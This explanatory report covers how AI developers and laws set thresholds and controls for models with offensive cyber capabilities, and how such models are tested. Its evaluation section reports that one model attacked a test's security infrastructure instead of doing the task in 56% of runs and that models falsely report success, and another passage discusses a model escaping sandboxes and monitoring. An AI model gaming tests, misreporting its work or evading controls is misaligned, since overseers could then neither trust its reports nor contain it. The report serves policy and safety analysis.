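# How AI developers decide on stricter controls for models with offensive cyber capabilities

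## What are offensive cyber capabilities, and why do defenders need them too?

Offensive cyber capabilities are the skills needed to break into a computer system: finding a weakness in its software, turning that weakness into a working attack, and moving from the first compromised machine to the attacker's target. Until recently, only a small number of people had these skills. General-purpose AI models, which also draft letters and write ordinary code, now have many of them, so the companies that build the models must decide how tightly to restrict their use. This decision is difficult because the people who protect computer systems use the same skills every day.

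### The life of one vulnerability

Suppose doctors' surgeries use a program called Clinicbook to let patients read their letters online. A programmer writes code to check that a visitor has logged in, but forgets to check that the letter belongs to that visitor. Any patient who alters the request a little can now read a stranger's letters. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Clinicbook's flaw was introduced during programming. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of such flaws, says others can arise as early as the design or as late as when a customer sets the program up.

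Nobody notices the flaw for two years, until someone finds it, perhaps a tester at the maker, a curious patient, a criminal, or an AI model that one of them has set to read the code. As long as the maker doesn't know about the flaw, no fix exists and the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The finder may then write an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. For Clinicbook, a short script that requests other patients' letters and saves them would be enough.

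A criminal who finds a flaw keeps it secret and uses the exploit or sells it. Someone who wants the flaw fixed can report it privately to the maker so that a fix exists before the details come out, which is called coordinated disclosure. The finder proposes a publication date, the maker negotiates, sometimes with a third party mediating, and the two publish together. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that the joint announcement typically omits the working demonstration so that attackers need longer to rebuild it.

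An older name for a similar practice is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC advises against the term because people disagreed about who was being irresponsible. Makers accused finders who published before a fix existed, and finders accused makers who took months to produce one. Both complaints have some merit. A public warning without a fix gives attackers an advantage for as long as the flaw stays open, but without a warning, the surgeries can't take even crude precautions, such as switching the letters page off for a week.

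Clinicbook's maker eventually releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects only the surgeries that install it, and an attacker can compare the old version with the new one to work out what the maker repaired. For a surgery that puts off the update, the flaw is quite possibly at its most dangerous on the day the patch is released. It is no longer a zero-day, but far more people know where to look, and the surgery's server is as weak as before.

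The gap between a patch's release and its installation matters more in practice than the attention paid to zero-days suggests. In *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* (May 2025), the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 drew on 337 incidents. Most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and even state-linked intruders often got in through vulnerabilities the victim had not patched in time, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). By December 2026 the NCSC was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK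 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

An AI model can do a great deal of damage without finding a zero-day if it helps attackers exploit old flaws quickly and easily. When a model finds flaws for defenders, nobody is protected until the software's maker writes a patch and many busy people install it.

### The stages of an intrusion

An exploit for Clinicbook gives an attacker some letters, but a serious attack on an organisation usually takes several steps, and exploiting a vulnerability may be only one of them. Security workers divide these steps in various ways; a simple version has five stages. Most of the stages also occur in a penetration test, in which a system's owner hires someone to attack it and report what they managed to do.

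| Stage | What the intruder does | Does it occur in an authorised penetration test? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what systems the organisation runs and which of them face the internet | Yes |
| Entry | Gets a first foothold, through a vulnerability, a stolen password or a deceived employee | Yes, by the methods the client allows |
| Gaining privileges | Turns an ordinary account into one with an administrator's powers | Yes |
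| Moving through the network | Uses the first machine to reach others | Yes, within agreed limits |
| Effect | Steals, alters or encrypts data, or stops a service | No; the tester shows harmlessly that it was possible, then writes a report |

Intruders often get in without exploiting a flaw in the code. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. A measure of offensive skill that counted only exploits would therefore miss part of what intruders do.

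An attack must succeed at all five stages, so reliability matters. If an attacker has an 80% chance of success at each stage and gets no second attempts, the chance of completing all five is about 33% (0.8^5). At 95% per stage, it rises to about 77%. These figures are only an illustration, because real intruders do get second attempts and the stages are not independent, but they help explain how moderate gains on single tasks can turn into a large gain on whole operations. Defenders, in turn, may need to block only one stage to stop an attack.

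### Why both sides do the same work

Large programs such as Clinicbook contain thousands of oddities that look dangerous, but most are harmless because some other check blocks them. Someone who suspects a flaw has to try it to learn whether it is real, which means writing the exploit or something close to it. A thief needs that proof before relying on the flaw. Defenders also need it to persuade the maker to look at their report ahead of fifty others, and they need the exploit again after the patch to see whether the attack still works.

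In the pilot of Project DROMOS, Britain's NCSC used frontier models to search government code for vulnerabilities and found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A person or a model must then establish which of these an attacker could actually use, which means developing exploits.

Giving such tools only to software makers would not be enough either. Makers provide the fixes, but they "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities" in their own products, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Outside researchers, hired testers and the organisations that run the software also find flaws. Restricting the search to makers would exclude these other finders without stopping criminals, who search without permission.

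Something is dual-use if it is useful for both attack and defence. The script that demonstrates the Clinicbook flaw is an unusually clear example, because a hired tester and a thief can run exactly the same code. The two uses differ in who owns the server being tested or attacked, and whether that owner agreed. A contract may record the agreement, but nothing in the script shows whether one exists. Intent is even harder to establish, because a tester with a signed contract may copy patients' letters for private use, and a stranger with no contract may be about to send the maker a careful report.

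An AI model asked for such a script is in much the same position as someone who sees only the script. A user who claims to have the owner's permission, and pastes in a letter that appears to prove it, may be lying. Clues about the person and the target help, but a model often has few of them. A request that names a hospital's live server is more worrying than one about a practice machine, and an account with a long history of ordinary security work deserves more trust than one opened an hour ago.

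Some cyber tasks are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than others. Writing a patch is nearly always defensive. Software that encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom demand has few legitimate uses, though a firm rehearsing its response to such an attack may want a harmless imitation. Finding flaws and proving that they are exploitable is harder to classify, because it is the work defenders most want help with and also what makes a capable model dangerous. A developer therefore can't just refuse the plainly offensive requests and allow the rest.

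### Assistance and autonomy

A model can contribute to an attack in two ways. It can assist a person, who asks how a protocol works, gets a script, runs it, comes back with the error message and decides what to try next. Or someone can give the model a goal and tools, and leave it to plan, act, read the results and change course until it succeeds or the money runs out. That person still chooses the goal but no longer supplies the skill or the hours of work.

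When a model assists an attacker, the usual question is how much uplift it provides, meaning how much more the attacker can achieve with the model than with the tools they already have. Uplift depends heavily on the attacker's skill. A beginner may be able to do something for the first time, while an expert may only save an afternoon. Even with a perfect script, a beginner can still fail at the next stage because they lack judgement. The operation is also still limited by the time people can spend working on it.

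Autonomy loosens that limit. If a model can run the whole chain by itself, one person can start a hundred operations as easily as one, and the limit becomes the cost of computing. Autonomy also makes misuse harder to spot, because the developer has to judge a long series of small actions, most of which look like routine system administration. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses task length as a rough measure of autonomy, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI describes such measures as inexact, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and finish others that people find hard.

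AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can do no harm. The range was built to resemble a well-defended company, with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of their target without human help in every run that finished, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and the trial did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

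That last omission is a reason to assess assistance and autonomy separately, because a result about one is weak evidence about the other. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC saw no real attack in which AI enabled a new class of attack, techUK reported. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected the harm to come from old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at far greater scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. This is what one would expect if attackers were mostly using models as assistants. But the year ended before OpenAI released either of the models in AISI's trial, and investigators do not always learn what tools an intruder used, so we can infer little from this record about what more autonomous models will do.

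### Weights, refusals and classifiers

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text and actions. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model, and then cannot monitor its use or withdraw it.

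A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. One kind is refusal, where the model itself declines a request. Developers train this tendency into the model's weights, so someone who has the weights can try to train it out. Another kind is a classifier, a separate automated check, often a smaller model, that labels requests, outputs or actions as allowed or suspect. Depending on what the developer chooses, the system might respond to a suspect label by blocking the answer, sending the request to a weaker model or alerting a human reviewer. The classifiers run on the developer's own servers, so they can't check a copy of the model that someone else is running. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore also a safeguard.

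Refusals and classifiers both run into the Clinicbook problem because they rely on text and actions, which don't show whether the owner gave permission. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 requests for exploit work come from criminals, and that a classifier blocks 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would block 90 criminal requests and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would come from criminals. A looser setting would block fewer honest users but let more criminals through. A better classifier would improve this tradeoff, but it still couldn't distinguish between requests that differ only in whether the owner gave permission.

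### Which models, and which users

A developer therefore has two decisions to make. The first is which models are capable enough to justify the strictest controls, given that every control also obstructs someone's legitimate work. Developers usually decide this using a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's top cyber threshold, called Critical, covers a model that can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". It also covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

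The other decision is who gets access. If a developer can't tell from a request whether the work is honest, it can check the person who sent it and give verified security workers a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and requires additional vetting for broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Vetting is easiest for a bank with a security department and a legal team. A volunteer who maintains a small component used in Clinicbook and a thousand other programs may need the stronger model just as much but has far fewer credentials to show.

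## Where do developers and laws draw the line for stricter controls?

Developers set most of the thresholds for stricter controls. Each large AI company publishes a safety framework listing the dangers it takes most seriously and what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to cause them. The companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

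*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several ways a company can draw the line. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all the companies discussed here belong. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Estimating the risk itself would be more useful, but nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. Most companies use capability thresholds because testers can check what a model can do. Meta starts with specific disasters and assesses how much a model would help cause them.

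Most of the frameworks cover the risk that a model will let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and the risk that it will carry out whole attacks by itself. The Forum sees an emerging consensus here, but it looks weaker on a close reading of the definitions. The companies disagree about how well defended the target must be and how much harm must follow, and one of them has no cyber threshold.

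### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI first decides whether a danger is worth tracking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the danger must meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the capability in question.
3. Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
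4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage comes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI's ability to speed up AI research all meet the criteria. The severity threshold is so high that a criminal attack that encrypted one hospital's records would fall far below it. OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other safeguards.

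OpenAI rates a model High in cyber when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In practice, this means each attack takes much less work by skilled people. OpenAI names two ways this could happen. The model could automate a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target, presumably a system whose owner has taken sensible steps to close the usual ways in. Or it could automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

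A model meets OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it can produce zero-day exploits of every severity, or new kinds of attack, that work against hardened targets with little or no human help. OpenAI intends Critical to differ in kind from High. Its concern at High is a larger volume of familiar attacks, enough to upset the offence-defence balance (whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more), while at Critical it fears that one person acting alone could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

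The thresholds also take effect at different times. OpenAI must protect a High model's weights during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model to the public. If a model is High in cyber, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before using it on a large scale inside the company. A High rating in the other two areas does not trigger this requirement. OpenAI reasons that a model good at breaking into systems might also get past the isolated environments and monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk.

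OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI wrote this text in April 2025, when it had no Critical model, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first Critical model. Both announcements repeat the 2025 definition almost word for word. The September announcement mentions no new version of the framework, so the April 2025 thresholds appear to have still been in force when OpenAI made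 the designation.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its tightened security requirements and continued other work under stricter controls. By September it had also described in a blog post what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. They must stop malicious users from building zero-day exploits or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but they are not quite a standard that an outsider could check the company against. OpenAI complied with its own text if it had a fuller standard before it resumed work, but its public announcements don't show whether it had one.

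To decide whether a model is High or Critical, OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group weighs all the evidence, may ask for deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without waiting for the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

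This procedure leaves room for judgement, which OpenAI has sometimes used cautiously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on legal compliance, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But OpenAI could also use its judgement less cautiously. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The objection is fair, since OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and decides for itself what is sufficient.

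### Google's estimate of harm

Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels", a phrase unrelated to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets one for cyber. A model reaches it if it provides enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

This definition doesn't mention zero-days, hardened targets or autonomy. A model could meet it by running attacks alone or by tutoring thousands of criminals with limited skills. That breadth is useful because a model can do damage in ways that a list of specific capabilities would miss. But Google must estimate harm before it can tell whether a model meets the definition, and it publishes no figure for "severe".

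Google also sets an earlier warning level, called an alert threshold, to catch models that might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the main one and plans a response, usually new safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, it may raise the alert threshold instead. That can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it means that the people who respond to an alert can also raise the threshold that triggers it. In the April 2026 version, Google added a separate tier for harms that are significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and models that might escape human control, but it does not cover cyber.

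Once a model reaches the cyber threshold, Google must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release. It also recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google accepts that governments might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the harm, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. That argument relies on defenders adapting quickly. There is some reason to doubt that they will, because the NCSC found that even state-linked intruders often got in through unpatched vulnerabilities.

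Google does not require safeguards against misuse when it uses a model internally or develops it further. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk of misuse by its own staff. OpenAI would require controls for large-scale internal use of a model rated High, mainly because of what the model itself might do.

Google leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function" but does not name it, so an outsider who disagreed with a decision could not tell from the framework whom to ask about it. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier and the stronger security, but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

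### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. Its thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in positions of trust that could sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research in fields where sudden progress would be dangerous. The gap is fairly new, since as of January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed a cyber entry for Anthropic, covering models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.

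In between, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

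Cyber risk can still affect Anthropic's decisions. The company publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that danger. The policy is aimed at catastrophes on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a large enough cyber attack might qualify. Anthropic (2026) also notes in its log of changes to the policy that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. The company restricted one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cyber capabilities, which shows that a company can impose strict controls without a threshold.

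Developers have some reason to decide on cyber controls by judgement rather than by a fixed threshold. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold, and a definition written too early may focus attention on the wrong capability. But a threshold also lets outsiders notice when a company fails to act. Without one, if Anthropic released a model with strong offensive skills and light controls, critics could call the decision unwise but would struggle to show that it had broken its own rules on cyber.

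Outsiders have a small role. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. These powers do not include a veto over a release.

### Meta's three outcomes

Meta's framework, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, starts from three outcomes:

- Cyber 1 is the automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example one with every patch installed and more than a password needed to log in.
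- Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.
- Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams on a large scale.

Starting from outcomes keeps attention on the harm itself, including fraud, which the other three companies' cyber thresholds do not mention. But the Forum points out that somebody has to think of the right scenarios in advance and build realistic tests for them. Because Cyber 2 depends on how fast the model is relative to defenders, the same model could also meet the definition one year and miss it the next if makers started patching faster.

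### The four rules side by side

| Developer | What the rule measures | Does human involvement matter? | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: whether the model removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: whether it can produce zero-day exploits or devise new attacks against hardened targets | Yes, especially at Critical, where the model needs at most a broad goal | High: safeguards before release, and for large-scale internal use. Critical: safeguards during development too | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
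| Google | Whether the model's help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm at severe scale | No | An alert threshold prompts a closer look; the main threshold requires a safety case before general release | An internal governance function that Google does not name |
| Anthropic | Nothing specific to cyber | No rule | Case-by-case judgement, which Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports | Anthropic; its trust can request outside review of those reports |
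| Meta (January 2026) | How far the model brings one of three outcomes within reach | Yes for the first two outcomes, which require automation; no for fraud | Stricter treatment the closer the model brings an attacker to an outcome | Meta |

Suppose a developer trains a model called Ferret. Given the name of an ordinary company with a few missing patches and some reused passwords, Ferret will usually take over the network by morning without further help. It fails against a company that has installed every patch and protected every login, and it finds no zero-days in well-secured software.

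OpenAI would probably rate Ferret High. Ferret lets one criminal attack hundreds of companies at once, which removes a bottleneck that has always limited this kind of crime. The rating is debatable because a network with missing patches may not count as "reasonably hardened". But OpenAI introduces its two examples with "including", so a model could presumably qualify by removing the bottleneck in some other way. Ferret is clearly not Critical, since it fails against hardened targets. OpenAI could release it once safeguards were in place.

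Under Meta's definitions, Ferret achieves none of the three outcomes. Cyber 1, which seems the closest match, applies only to attacks on networks that follow best practice, and Ferret fails against those networks. Cyber 2 does not apply because it requires zero-days, and Cyber 3 does not apply because Ferret is not a fraud tool. Meta might still treat Ferret more strictly if it decides that Ferret brings Cyber 1 closer.

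Google would have to estimate the harm. If Ferret led to 10,000 extra break-ins a year at an average cost of $200,000, the total would be $2 billion. Google might consider that severe, or it might decide that no single break-in was a "high impact" attack and that many modest ones don't meet the definition. The Forum says the industry as a whole has yet to settle how to treat help that is dangerous only because so many weak attackers receive it. Ferret would probably at least set off Google's alert threshold.

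Anthropic's policy sets no cyber threshold, so the company could either restrict Ferret heavily or choose not to without violating the policy.

Two other members of the Forum, Amazon and Microsoft, might also classify Ferret differently from each other. Amazon's threshold covers models that help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, so Ferret would fall short. Microsoft's second-highest level covers models that meaningfully help attackers of low or medium skill mount highly disruptive attacks, and Ferret could well reach it.

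Much of the disagreement is about how well protected the target must be. Some companies look only for models that could defeat the best defences, which makes sense if the main fear is an attack on a power grid. But many organisations have ordinary defences or worse, and Ferret could do great damage to them. The Forum also finds little agreement on what counts as security best practice, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant", so two careful companies could apply the same wording to the same model and reach different answers.

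### Clauses that let a developer relax its rules

If a rival has already released a model as capable as Ferret with hardly any safeguards, a developer that keeps its controls tight may obstruct honest users while criminals use the rival's model. Three of the four companies have written provisions for this situation.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Separately, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it already considers the risk from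 comparable models that other companies have deployed, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to that step. When OpenAI defended the release of Astra in September 2026, it cited Astra's safeguards and did not appeal to rivals' models.

Google treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. If a publicly available model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Similarly, it may accept less security for its model weights if other developers protect comparable models less well. Google does not require itself to announce when it relies on this argument.

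Anthropic commits to staying in line with its recommendations for the industry only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This commitment becomes stricter if its rivals cooperate, whereas OpenAI's clause starts with strict rules and permits exceptions.

The first argument for such clauses concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it to everyone deprives security teams of it and protects hardly anybody. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Google similarly says that some protections have limited social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Putting the exception in writing also has some value. A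 company under commercial pressure might well relax its rules anyway, and people can at least see from a published clause what conditions it was supposed to meet.

One objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month with one carelessly released model. Five other developers then relax their controls in turn, each raising the number of attacks by 5%. Each can accurately call its own contribution small, but together they raise the total by about 28% (1.05^5). Another model is also rarely a perfect substitute for the first, since it may be cheaper or more reliable, and criminals can switch to it after losing an account elsewhere.

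It is also hard to show that two models are equivalent. The Forum notes that developers' results are difficult to compare because they test their models with different tools and instructions. A company knows even less about a rival's safeguards, since it can see only what the rival discloses and what outsiders have managed to test. The company making the comparison also has a commercial interest in the result.

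OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival solves part of this problem, because two developers that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But either could still lower its safeguards towards those of a third company that had made no such promise, so the least careful developer would have a good deal of influence over how far the others lowered theirs.

Some form of exception seems hard to avoid, because a rule that doesn't account for what attackers can already obtain will eventually impose burdens with no benefit. The public announcement is the condition most worth keeping, because it lets outsiders dispute the comparison before other companies rely on the same precedent. Google's version would be stronger if it required an announcement too.

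### What the law adds

Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks, one of which is cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this category as covering models that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making it much easier for malicious people to start or by greatly increasing the damage they can do. Automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the scaling up of attacks both count. The category applies whether or not a human is involved, so Ferret would need a serious assessment under the Code even though it fails against hardened targets.

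California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to OpenAI's summary, this includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is far lower than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

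The cyber part of the Californian definition covers only cyberattacks that the model itself conducts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A criminal who gives Ferret a target and leaves it to run alone may well have produced such an attack, but one who uses a model as an adviser and types every command personally has not, however bad the result. The harm must also come from a single incident. Ferret's 10,000 break-ins cost $2 billion in total, but if each counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. A single break-in at a company whose software runs in thousands of others might reach it.

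New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for this law, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The laws' basis in company frameworks helps explain why they leave so much of the detail to developers.

OpenAI used its existing thresholds in its response to these laws. Its compliance document sorts cyber capability into three tiers. The second closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of High and the third its definition of Critical, so the same tests can serve both the framework and the laws. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it said the framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still has a legal duty under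 SB 53, which it addresses in a separate compliance document.

The powers to check or overrule a developer differ more than the definitions do. OpenAI promises to work with independent testers when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and when testing is "available and feasible", but the testers only advise the company, which makes the decision itself. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. California's attorney general can seek fines from a developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, but the state's law, SB 53, gives no official the power to approve a model before release or to set the threshold. A developer that weakened its own cyber threshold, published the change with its reasons and then followed the new version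 would probably comply with the law.

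## How is a model tested against that line?

Testers have three main ways to find out whether a model has reached a developer's threshold. They can give it a benchmark, which is a set of problems whose answers they already know. They can put it in a cyber range and tell it to capture something. Or specialists can have it look for usable flaws in real, current software where none are yet known. Testing on real software comes closest to measuring what a Critical rating describes, but it is slow and expensive, and it rarely allows a fair comparison between two models.

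### Benchmarks

Suppose a tester turns Clinicbook, the imaginary program for reading doctors' letters, into a benchmark problem. The tester installs the old version that lacks the check, gives the model the code and asks for a script that fetches a stranger's letter. A small program checks whether the letter arrived. Because no expert has to judge the answer, the tester can run hundreds of problems like this overnight and reuse them on next month's model.

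If Clinicbook's maker has published the details of the flaw and a researcher has posted a demonstration, a model trained afterwards may have the solution in its training data. This is called contamination, and it means testers can't tell how much of the model's score comes from skill and how much from memorization. Using newer flaws reduces the problem, but only until the next model's training data includes them.

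Benchmarks also become less useful when models solve nearly every task in them, which testers call saturation. Britain's AISI ran into this problem in 2026 with a suite of short cyber tasks. It uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, with success rates near 100% on the longest tasks. AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or a new trend, and the suite had no harder tasks that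 could help it find out.

A model may also score points without solving the problem. OpenAI tested for this using the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models develop exploits. It gave models a chance to attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model before Astra, tried this in 56% of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* addresses a simpler problem, models that falsely report success, by scoring them from network traffic and machine logs instead of their own claims.

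### What else changes a score

Two careful testers can get very different results from the same model, partly because they set different budgets. Budgets are usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI limited each of its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, and expected that without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Longer attacks need far more tokens. In AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens.

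A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solves 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's four attempts had been independent of each other, it would have solved about 96%. Its later attempts evidently failed on many of the same tasks as its first, so more attempts would probably not have closed the gap with Astra.

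Testers also have to give the model tools, usually through software, often called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. Poor scaffolding can hide a model's real ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI accepts its results may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because nobody tuned those models for the tests.

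Finally, testers often switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. A test with the safeguards on measures the help that an ordinary customer could get. OpenAI's September results for Astra are somewhere in between, because they reflect the access it gives to vetted defenders, not the public settings. A capability score therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the public product is, and a model that scores low with safeguards on may still be capable without them.

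### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Benchmarks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to use many skills in sequence. A cyber range tests the whole sequence. In AISI's early ranges, experts arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps, starting with the attacker already having access to the network.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, much like the ones that the imaginary model Ferret takes over by morning. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. In AISI's later tests, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. If a model couldn't retry failed steps, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% at every step to finish all 32 six times out of ten. Models can retry, but the figure gives some idea of how reliable they must be. The difference between the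 two models is less informative, because two equally good models would fairly often differ by that much with only ten attempts each.

Cooling Tower is a shorter, seven-step range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

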